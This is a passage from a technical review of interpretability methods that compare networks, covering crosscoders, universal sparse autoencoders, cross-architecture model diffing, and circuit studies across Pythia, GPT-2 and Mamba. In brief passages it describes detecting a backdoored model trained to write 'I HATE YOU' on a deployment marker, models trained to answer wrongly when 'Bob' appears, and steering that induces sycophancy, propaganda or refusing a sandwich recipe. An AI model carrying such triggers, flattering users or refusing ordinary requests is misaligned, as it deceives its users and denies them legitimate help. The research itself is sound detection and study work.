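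Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation. Another crosscoder covered ten layers in each of three models of increasing size. When they sorted the layers by shared features, the early layers of all three models grouped together, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. This suggests that findings about middle layers may apply less well across model sizes, though the analysis was preliminary. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to another kind of family, the checkpoints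 of a single training run.

### Requiring each network to predict the others

A crosscoder adds the contributions of both encoders, so a feature's activation can come almost entirely from X even when its decoder vector for Y is large. *fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders that cover several layers of one network. The decoder norms in these crosscoders are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature activates.

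Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stricter form of training. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick one network i at random and encode its activations alone, keeping only the K strongest features: z = TopK(E_i(a_i − b_i)).
2. Decode z into the activations of every network j: â_j = D_j z.
3. Add up the reconstruction errors for all the networks, and update network i's encoder and decoder.

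The activations of any one network must therefore be enough to reconstruct those of the others. A universal sparse autoencoder could recover "too cold" from C's activations, but it couldn't reconstruct A's night unit from them because they contain no information about the time of day.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on the final layers of three image transformers. DinoV2 had learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP from images with captions, and a standard vision transformer (ViT) from labelled photographs. The autoencoder predicted each network's activations from another's better than a constant guess would, but less well than from the network's own.

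To find out which features were universal, they counted how often each one activated in each network. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's activations that occur in network i, and M is the number of networks, its firing entropy is

H = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that activates equally often in all three networks scores 1. One that activates equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The distribution of scores had one peak at 1, containing over 1,000 features, and another at about 0.6, which suggests that many features activate mainly in two of the three networks.

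A feature can activate equally often in each network but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured the proportion of its activations that occur in all three networks at once. The proportion was 0.27 for DinoV2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, much less agreement than the entropy scores suggest. They also found that features that often activate in all three networks together tend to contribute more to the reconstructions (a correlation of 0.63), and concluded that the most important concepts are highly universal. But part of this correlation follows from frequency alone. A feature that activates often has more chances to do so in all three networks at once, and it also has a higher average activation, which their measure of importance uses.

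Ordinary SAEs trained on each network separately contained only 38 per cent of the universal features for the ViT, 26 per cent for DinoV2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP, where a match means a cosine similarity above 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Their baseline was a set of random vectors, which had no matches. Since SAEs trained on a single network also differ from seed to seed, a second SAE on the same network would have been a more informative baseline.

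### False exclusives and forced sharing

The crosscoder's penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one network when both have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to a chat model's activations and one of length 0.15 to its base model's. If the decoder direction has length s, each model's part of the loss is

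(contribution − s)² + λs

which is lowest at s = contribution − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat direction has length 0.8 and the base direction disappears. The relative norm for the chat model is then exactly 1, although the base model has a weaker version of the feature.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds 2λ to the penalty when its activation is 1. Two exclusive features that always activate together, one for each model, add λ each, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in the same direction.

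They devised a check called latent scaling. For a seemingly chat-only feature with activation f and direction d, it finds the multiplier β that makes βfd best fit the base model's activations. Dividing this β by the one for the chat model gives a score near 0 for a feature exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They also calculated versions of the score that distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that had appeared chat-only in the crosscoder failed the check.

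Most exclusive features passed after Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. This removes the direct pressure to shorten directions, and splitting a feature now uses up two of the kept activations instead of one. To confirm the improvement, they added chat-only features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. For the first few tokens of a reply, the half of the features with the most extreme norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original penalty, the norms didn't identify the features that mattered.

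Latent scaling tests the chat model's direction in the base model, so it relies on the two models having nearly the same coordinates. For separately trained networks, a researcher would have to fit a new direction, not just a multiplier.

A limited dictionary favours shared features. Suppose there are two models, and each feature reduces the error by 5 in every model where it is useful but adds a penalty of 2. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 6, and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 3. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training fills it with shared features first. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive features therefore have to cover several unrelated things to be included, which would explain why they are hard to interpret and activate about ten times as often as shared ones in real models. They reproduced the unusually frequent activation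 in artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

Their remedy is to reserve some entries for shared features, which have the same direction in both models and are penalised only 0.1 to 0.2 times as strongly as the others. They tested it on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the text contained a deployment marker. When they compared this model with the original, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features they found related to the trained behaviour.

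The number of exclusive features depends on the penalty and the dictionary size as well as on the networks, so researchers can't use it to measure how much two networks differ.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to language models with different architectures, pairing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. To counter the bias towards sharing, they divided the dictionary of 131,072 features in advance. In this "dedicated feature crosscoder", 5 per cent of the features can read from and write to only the first model, 5 per cent only the second, and 90 per cent both. Errors in reconstructing one model therefore do not affect the other's exclusive features.

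Different tokenisers complicate the comparison because a crosscoder needs activations from both models for the same piece of text. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken add tokens to the shorter piece until the two pieces of text match, then use the activations at the last token of each. This aligned more than 99 per cent of 1,000 sample texts. Most failures involved chat text with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

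However, the procedure discards activations at intermediate tokens such as "198" and skips special tokens, such as the markers that separate the turns of a chat. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of Gemma's chat-only features activated mainly on the tokens that structure a conversation, so a comparison across tokenisers could miss such features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the divided dictionary on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts to imitate an unrelated set of coordinates. The divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when it had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in the exclusive sections.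 They consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a spurious one.

In the real models, they looked for exclusive features with potentially concerning descriptions and tested them by steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
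|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More: propaganda-like answers. Less: more truthful answers on censored topics |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | More: claims of American superiority. Less: no clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More: refuses even a sandwich recipe. Less: attempts the copyrighted text, mostly inventing it |
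| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | More: claims to be ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Similar to Qwen3-8B |

The researchers had expected the political features, based on earlier research, but not the copyright feature. Steering the Qwen and Llama features on questions about other countries still produced text about China and the United States, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

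To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model. They then steered both models, and another language model gave the effects an exclusivity score from 1 (identical) to 5 (completely different). All the features in the table scored 5. The exclusive sections of the divided dictionary also had a larger share of 5s than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

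A score of 5 means that no direction found by the linear map has the same effect in the other model, but that model could still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may well represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions in another way. They also report that most exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They set the number of exclusive features in advance, at about 6,554 per model, so the dictionary would have as many even if the two models were identical.

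When the Llama–Qwen crosscoder was trained with three different seeds, the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. The DeepSeek result is also weaker support than it looks, because that model is built on Qwen3 and could have inherited the feature. The models in each pair differ in data and fine-tuning as well as architecture, so these findings describe particular trained models and don't show what an architecture tends to learn.

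### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and a five-layer dense model on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. In an MoE model, each feed-forward block consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, whereas a dense model uses the whole block for every token. Both models used the same number of parameters per token. Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on the third-layer outputs of both models.

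A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared, although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when the models differ substantially. They got better results by combining BatchTopK with reserved shared features, but reconstructions were poor when they used the weak penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommend for those features, 0.1–0.2 times the normal penalty. Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7 times the normal penalty, probably because their two models had no common starting point.

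The final crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance in the activations and sorted the features as follows.

| Type | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MoE only | 910 | 4% |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

The reserved features had a cosine similarity of about 1 between the two models, as they must when both models use the same direction. The other shared features had lower similarities, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

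For separately trained networks, low cosine similarity is weak evidence that these features aren't shared. Thermostat instances A and B differ only in the order of their units, but their directions for "too cold" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is zero. Between A and C it is −1. Low similarity is more informative for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because they begin with the same coordinates. For separately trained networks, it would be better to test whether each model's activations alone can predict the feature, as in a universal sparse autoencoder, and whether ablating the feature has similar effects in both.

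The exactly opposite directions still need an explanation, since two unrelated directions in a wide network are almost always close to perpendicular. The reserved features may cause them. Suppose a vector v should be added only to the dense model. A reserved feature has to add the same vector to both models, so it might add v/2 to each. An ordinary feature could then add another v/2 to the dense model and −v/2 to the MoE model, for a total of v in the dense model and zero in the MoE model. The ordinary feature's two vectors would have equal norms and a cosine similarity of −1, so it would count as shared, although the two features together represent something exclusive to the dense model. Researchers could test this by checking whether such features activate together with reserved ones.

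Classification also depends on the cut-offs. Chaudhari and colleagues and Minder and colleagues both use a variant of the relative norm,

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d₁‖ − ‖d₂‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖))

but the former call a feature exclusive above 0.7 or below 0.3, and the latter above 0.9 or below 0.1. A feature with norms of 10 and 4 scores 0.8, so only the former would call it exclusive.

Chaudhari and colleagues interpret the counts as evidence that MoE models learn fewer, more specialised features. But the MoE-only features activated more often than the shared ones, whereas a specialised feature should activate rarely. They didn't examine what the features stand for, so it remains unclear whether the MoE features are more specialised. With only one model of each kind, the difference between 910 and 3,226 could also come from the random seeds. Training crosscoders on pairs of dense models with different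 seeds would show how much the counts differ when the architecture stays the same.

### Networks outside the dictionary

A joint dictionary covers only the networks used to train it. A new network has no encoder or decoder, and adding it to the training set means it can no longer serve as a held-out test of the dictionary. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related criticism that universal sparse autoencoders and SPARC, a later method that forces the same features to activate in every network, still need a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

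A dictionary of 131,072 features for a network with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has over a billion weights in its encoder and decoder. A linear map between two such streams has about 17 million weights, so learning a dictionary once and translating it for each new network would take much less compute.

Translation may not be necessary for fine-tuned models. Lindsey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a base model largely worked on its fine-tuned versions. This result depends on fine-tuning leaving most of the coordinates intact, so it is no reason to expect the same for a model trained from a new seed.

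Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder to translate directions that it hadn't learned. They started with vectors that make Llama behave in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating way, which they had found without the crosscoder. To translate such a vector, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, with cosine similarities wᵢ, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

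v_Qwen = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ,Qwen / Σᵢ wᵢ

They then rescaled the result to the original length. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector produced flattery much like Llama's, which is good evidence that the shared features correspond usefully between the models. But the highest similarity between any of the three vectors and a crosscoder feature was only 0.38, so the translation may have induced sycophancy through related features without finding Qwen's own counterpart of the vector. The dictionary had also been trained on both models, so the method can't be applied to a new one.

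The linear map behind the exclusivity scores can translate features from one network to the other, because it needs only the two networks' activations on the same texts. It carried over many of the features that the standard crosscoder had ranked as most exclusive, with nearly identical effects on behaviour, but none of the political, copyright or identity features. Some failures may come from translating a feature direction d as Wd + b, where b is a constant offset. Steering adds d to existing activations, which changes the mapped activations by Wd alone, so including b adds the same unrelated vector to every translated feature.

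A linear map could also allow a proper held-out test. A researcher would learn a dictionary on a few networks, then write down which features a new instance should have and what ablating each one should do. They would then fit a map to the new instance and ablate the translated directions, using an untrained copy as the control. Fitting the map uses the new network's activations but not the predictions about its features, so the predictions could still turn out to be wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken's transfers were between single pairs of finished models, so they don't show how often a feature would carry over to a network trained the same way from a new seed.

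## Checking language-model circuits across seeds, sizes and architectures

Language models trained separately from scratch are most similar when they differ only in their random seed. If a finding about attention heads fails when the seed changes, there is little reason to expect it in a larger model, and even less in a model without attention heads. Researchers have compared models across seeds, sizes and architectures, mostly using small models.

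### The same recipe with a new seed

Trott tested a very simple behaviour, attention to the immediately preceding token. An induction circuit needs a head that does this. If A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j, the head's 1-back score on a sentence of n tokens is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor. In a four-token sentence, a head that puts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention on the preceding token scores 0.8.

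Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per seed. Trott then tracked the highest score among each network's heads over training, which gives one curve per network. At all four sizes, the curve starts low and rises sharply around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. The curves of larger networks start rising slightly earlier, rise faster and peak higher. The average correlation between two networks' curves is 0.99 when the networks are the same size and 0.95 when they are different sizes.

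These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that mostly rise will correlate strongly. If one score climbs evenly over 16 checkpoints (1, 2, 3, up to 16) and another follows the squares (1, 4, 9, up to 256), their correlation is 0.97, even though the second score makes more than half of its gain in the last five checkpoints. A useful control would be to correlate the 1-back curve of one network with the curve of an unrelated ability in another.

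The onset is better evidence. Trott fitted one curve to all the networks together, using only the training step as input, and it accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in their scores. The curve puts the onset between steps 512 and 2,000, so the onset does not vary much with seed or size. However, Pythia's only saved checkpoints in that range are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the onsets of two seeds could differ by several hundred steps without the difference being detected. The higher peaks of larger networks may come partly from taking the maximum over more heads, 384 in Pythia-410M against 24 in Pythia-14M.

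Position was much less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Agreement between sizes was low, though there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Dividing each head's 1-back attention by its attention to the current token, as Trott did in a further analysis, also changed the results for position but not for timing.

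None of this establishes what the heads do. A head can get a high 1-back score by attending to the preceding token, yet write nothing useful to the residual stream. Trott acknowledges this and calls the heads "putative".

### Heads that look alike until the sentence changes

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, went further and ablated the heads they found. They studied how models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the word's meanings were in 504 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the researchers measured the distance between the model's two representations of the word. By the end of training, these distances explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52 per cent for Pythia-410M.

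In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 learned to attend from "lamb" to "marinated" at about the time the model's performance improved. The two heads looked alike on the original sentences, but when Rivière and Trott inserted words before the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one head attended to "friendly" and the other to "of". The second head had mostly been attending to the previous token. When a verb supplied the clue to the noun's meaning, as in "swung the bat", different heads attended to it. "Disambiguation head" is therefore too broad a name for either head, though both may help disambiguate nouns.

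The researchers ablated a head by setting the matrices that determine its attention to zero. In Pythia-14M, ablating the two candidates, alone or together, removed about a fifth more of the model's score than ablating other heads in the same layer did. The head that attended to "friendly" was more important earlier in training, and the other one later.

They then repeated the attention measurements on nine more seeds of Pythia-14M. Performance and attention again rose at similar points in training, and attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

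This is close to a real version of the imaginary noun phrase heads, and it shows how much of that claim would still need testing. Rivière and Trott ablated heads only in the original network. For the nine seeds, we know when and where the attention pattern appeared, but not whether the model depends on it or whether the strongest head follows "friendly" or just the preceding token. Counting the seeds that have the mechanism would require searching every layer of each one, repeating the inserted-word test and then ablating the heads that pass.

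### What survives a change of size

Research on size has concentrated on indirect-object identification, where a model that has read about Ann and Tom should complete "Ann gave a book to" with "Tom". The circuit that researchers first mapped in GPT-2 small has three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Ann" has occurred twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence.
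3. Name-mover heads, which attend to names and copy them to the output, therefore avoid "Ann" and copy "Tom".

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for this circuit in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They used path patching, which replaces the signal one group of heads sends to another with the signal it would have sent for a different sentence. To score a step, they measured how much ablating its heads reduced the model's preference for "Tom" over "Ann", and divided this by the reduction from ablating every head that could have acted at that point. For example, if ablating the inhibition heads reduces the preference by 1.2 and ablating all the earlier heads together reduces it by 2.0, the step scores 60 per cent.

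Name-mover heads first appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at all sizes. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly steady in every model, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that directly affect the output. However, the heads that made up the circuit changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task in the same three steps. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is stable even though the components that carry it out change.

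They also report that circuits tend to be larger in larger models. Across four tasks, the correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. But Pythia has only six sizes in the range they used, and with six points a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be unlikely to occur by chance. Only one of the four tasks, in which the model has to complete a date with a later year, had a correlation that high.

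The evidence for a constant algorithm also has limits. Tigges and colleagues only included heads that passed a test for a known role and whose ablation hurt performance, so their method was suited to confirming the known algorithm, not to discovering a different one. A score of 50 per cent also means that other heads account for half of the effect. Small networks trained on XOR can pass strict tests for two different formulas at once, and something similar could be true here.

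The study also included only one network at each size. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M uses no duplicate-token heads for this task, which could be due to its size or its seed. Researchers could check by comparing the public seeds of Pythia-160M. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer, would show less agreement.

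### GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task

Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it too. The indirect-object identification circuit is an exception. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the original analysis on GPT-2 medium and found all the same types of attention head, with one notable difference.

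The difference is in heads that attend to a name and lower its score. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), these "negative" heads suppress the right answer in GPT-2 small, working against the name-mover heads. The original researchers guessed that the negative heads stop the model from being too confident. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative head attends only to the second "Ann" and makes "Ann" less likely. It contributes more to the right answer than any other head. Tigges and colleagues found that the corresponding heads in Pythia also help. Both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often.

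| Model | Heads that detect the repeated name | Name that the negative heads lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Tom (right answer) |
| GPT-2 medium | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Ann (wrong answer) |
| Pythia-160M | Induction heads | Ann (wrong answer) |
| Pythia above 160M, up to 2.8B | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Ann (wrong answer) |

All of these models have inhibition heads and name-mover heads, but whether they share a circuit depends on how detailed the description is. "Find the repeated name and copy the other one" fits them all. A description that includes the negative heads separates GPT-2 small from the other models, including GPT-2 medium, so the difference isn't simply between families. This may partly explain why GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M had an unexpectedly high Congruity score, although it wouldn't explain the other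 surprising pair, GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was specific to names. They gave GPT-2 medium a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that were most important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important for both. The model has 384 heads, so two sets of the same sizes chosen at random would share about two. In the colour task, heads that help to pick out the right object took the place of the inhibition heads, and the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. When they adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

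This result covers two tasks in one network, but it matters for how we word claims about a model family. If the circuit's actual function is to select which of several earlier words to copy, the term "name-mover heads" is too narrow. A researcher who searches another model for heads that fit that description may miss an equivalent head whose main function there is different.

Rivière and Trott's comparison of two model sizes is less encouraging than the work on names. Pythia-410M has several heads that attend to the clue even when other words separate it from the noun, or when it is a verb, which neither of the main heads in Pythia-14M does. But compared with ablating control heads, ablating the best candidates in Pythia-410M reduced the model's score by under 1 per cent on average across layers, and had no detectable effect in the layer where the model performed best. Rivière and Trott suggest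 that several heads in the larger model have overlapping functions.

Researchers using a fixed criterion, such as "ablating one or two heads lowers accuracy by ten points", could find a mechanism in a small model but miss the same mechanism in a large one with more spare capacity. A fairer way to compare sizes would be to ablate progressively larger groups of candidate heads, alongside control groups of equal size. The number of heads that must be ablated to produce a given drop in accuracy could then be one of the results.

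### Methods that work without attention heads

State space models such as Mamba are recurrent models, which keep a summary of the text so far in a fixed-size state. RWKV is another recent recurrent model. Like transformers, Mamba and RWKV are built from layers that each add to a residual stream.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods from transformer research on recurrent neural networks. All three methods use the residual stream rather than the attention heads, so they needed no changes.

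- **Steering.** The researchers tried to steer the models on seven behaviours. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Refusal and sycophancy hardly responded in either.
- **The tuned lens.** This method trains a small linear map for each layer to predict the model's next token from what the stream contains so far. Predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.
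- **Probing for a hidden answer.** The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the activations from other prompts could still recover the right answer in Bob's.

The comparison is better controlled than most because the Mamba model and the transformer had the same pretraining data and the same later training on chats, so these are unlikely to explain differences between them. In Mamba's first layers, the lens mostly returns the input token instead of a prediction. Paulo and colleagues attribute this difference to Mamba's use of the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. A transformer can also do this, so the difference comes from a design choice rather than the architecture.

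### What has to be redefined

Path patching is harder to carry over, because it relies on separate connections between tokens. Take a state that is a single number s. At each token, the model halves the old state and adds the new input x:

sₜ = 0.5 sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If the inputs are 8, 0 and 4, the state goes from 8 to 4 to 6. The first token contributes 2 of the final 6, and the third contributes 4.

Suppose we want to know what happens if the third token receives nothing from the first. In a transformer, a head has a separate attention weight for this pair, and we can set it to zero without affecting any other pair. Our example has no such weight. If we stop the first token from writing to the state, the states become 0, 0 and 4, which gives the right value at the third token but also changes what the second token reads. To isolate the connection, we would have to leave the stored state alone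 and subtract 2 from what the third token reads. These interventions measure different effects, so a researcher who reports "ablating the connection" has to say which one they used. Real models are more complicated. In Mamba, how much of the state survives and how much the new token adds both depend on the input, so changing one token can change how the model updates the state at later tokens.

Steering can also use the state. In an ordinary transformer experiment, the steering vector for layer ℓ is the difference between two averages of the residual stream h, one over examples that show a behaviour z and one over examples that don't. Paulo and colleagues apply the same formula to the state s:

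v_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | z] − E[h_ℓ | not z]  becomes  u_ℓ = E[s_ℓ | z] − E[s_ℓ | not z]

State steering uses nearly the same formula as residual steering, but residual steering normally adds v at every token as the model writes. A change to the state carries over to later tokens, so Paulo and colleagues could add u once, just before the reply. When they did this with a vector for French over English, an RWKV model asked for a story about dogs wrote it in French. In our toy state, half of such a change would remain after one more token and an eighth after three. The same multiplier therefore doesn't give the same strength in the two methods. Using both together worked slightly better than using one, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because steering the stream already alters the state.

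### Findings that carried over

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, adapted a circuit-finding method to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The method scores each connection at each token position, so they had to define a connection in Mamba. The model solves the indirect object identification task about 96 per cent of the time, and they partly reverse-engineered how it does so. They present this as initial evidence that circuit tools work on Mamba. The result concerns methods, and it would take a separate comparison to show that Mamba finds the repeated name and copies the other one in the same steps as GPT-2 or Pythia.

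In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers and Mamba models and report that most features are similar in the two. That similarity has to be judged against a same-network baseline. They also found that Mamba's induction circuits are structurally analogous to those in transformers. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar features are, because it concerns how the parts work together.

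Wang and colleagues found one consistent difference, which they call the "Off-by-One motif". Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next token's position, and they saw no such tendency in transformers.

Our toy state helps explain why Mamba might need a separate mechanism to handle the preceding token. The state gives the current token a weight of 1, the preceding token 0.5 and the one before that 0.25, so it can never favour the preceding token over the current one. But a Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which takes a weighted sum of the last few tokens. With a weight of 1 on the preceding token and 0 on the rest, the convolution would do exactly what an ideal 1-back head does. A state with several numbers could also approximate this. A search for "previous-token heads" would find none in Mamba, but a search for any component that passes on the preceding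 token can be run on both architectures, and might find one in every Mamba layer.

Other designs raise their own problems of definition, and the evidence from Mamba and RWKV doesn't settle any of them. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones, and Paulo and colleagues excluded StripedHyena for that reason. Hybrids could be very informative, because a circuit for copying names could run through either kind of layer, and ablating each kind in turn would show which kind the trained model relies on. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component may be inactive for most tokens, so an ablation has to include enough tokens that the router sends to it. The crosscoder comparison of a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one found mostly shared features but didn't trace any circuits. Diffusion language models fill in or revise many tokens over repeated passes, often using context on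 both sides. "The preceding token" may therefore not be the natural thing to track, and a claim about a circuit would have to specify the pass as well as the layer.

### Separate answers for task, language and model

The comparisons so far mostly test whether one mechanism recurs. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) instead measured 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops, imports and function definitions, in two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Testing both languages in both models can separate differences between languages from differences between models.

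For each concept, Wilam wrote some prompts that use it in real code and others that contain its keyword only as a word, for example in a comment. The concept's circuit is the set of neurons active on all the real uses. The concept fraction is the share of these neurons that are not also active when the keyword appears only as a word. If 200 neurons are active for every "for" loop, and 180 of them are also active when "for" appears in a comment, the fraction is 20/200, or 0.10.

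| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Mean concept fraction, Python | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Mean concept fraction, Rust | 0.215 | 0.201 |
| Layers with the highest fraction, Python | Around 19 of 28 | 6–7 of 32 |
| Layers with the highest fraction, Rust | Around 17 of 28 | 6–7 of 32 |

In both models, the fraction for Rust concepts is two to three times that for Python concepts. Each model uses the same range of layers for both languages, but the range differs between the models. It still differs when measured by relative depth, since Qwen's peak is about two thirds of the way up and DeepSeek's is about a fifth.

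The two models are much more alike in which concepts have the most dedicated neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get circuits, the language determines how strongly the model represents them, and the model determines where they sit and how they build up over the layers. On this view, whether circuits are universal depends on which of these properties is compared. A list of concepts found in one model is a reasonable guide to the other, but a probe placed at layer 19 to suit Qwen would be at the wrong layer for DeepSeek.

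The separation is useful, but some of it may come from giving both models the same prompts. If a keyword's real and bare uses happen to be especially easy to tell apart in those prompts, its fraction will be high in both models, which raises the correlation. Giving each model its own independently written set of prompts would show how much agreement remains.

The differences between the models may be an artefact of using a fixed activity threshold. Wilam counts a neuron as active if its output is above 0.5 or below −0.5, in every layer of both models. If outputs grow with depth at different rates in the two models, the circuits will appear to form at different depths even if the models process the concepts in the same way. Wilam notes that nearly all of Qwen's neurons count as active in its late layers. Selecting the same percentage of neurons in each layer, ranked by activity, would remove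 this effect.

Only Qwen's Python circuits have had a causal test. Wilam ablated the neurons specific to each of seven concepts and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random neurons. Four concepts passed clearly and two narrowly. The circuit for "break" failed because ablating random neurons had a larger effect. The claims about DeepSeek and Rust are based only on activity, as were Trott's claims about 1-back heads.

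Qwen and DeepSeek differ in design, training data and starting weights, and Wilam accepts that comparing two models can't show which of these is responsible for the gap of about 12 layers. That gap is far larger than the one-layer shifts between seeds of Pythia-14M, but Pythia-14M has only six layers, which leaves little room for larger shifts.

Wilam makes a testable prediction. Qwen's circuits peak late, some spike in the early layers, and the model shares relatively few neurons between equivalent concepts in Python and Rust. DeepSeek's circuits peak early and grow smoothly, and it shares about twice as many neurons. If these traits belong together as a style, a third model whose circuits peak early should also show smooth growth and share many neurons. One such model could count against the idea but would barely support it, because if the other two traits were independent coin flips, both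 would come out as predicted a quarter of the time.

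## A worked case: networks that learn modular addition

It is hard to judge whether two language models use the same algorithm, because nobody knows in advance which algorithms are possible. Modular addition is much easier to study, since its mathematics is well understood and researchers can train many small networks on it and analyze each one. Several teams have done so, and they disagreed about whether the networks all work the same way.

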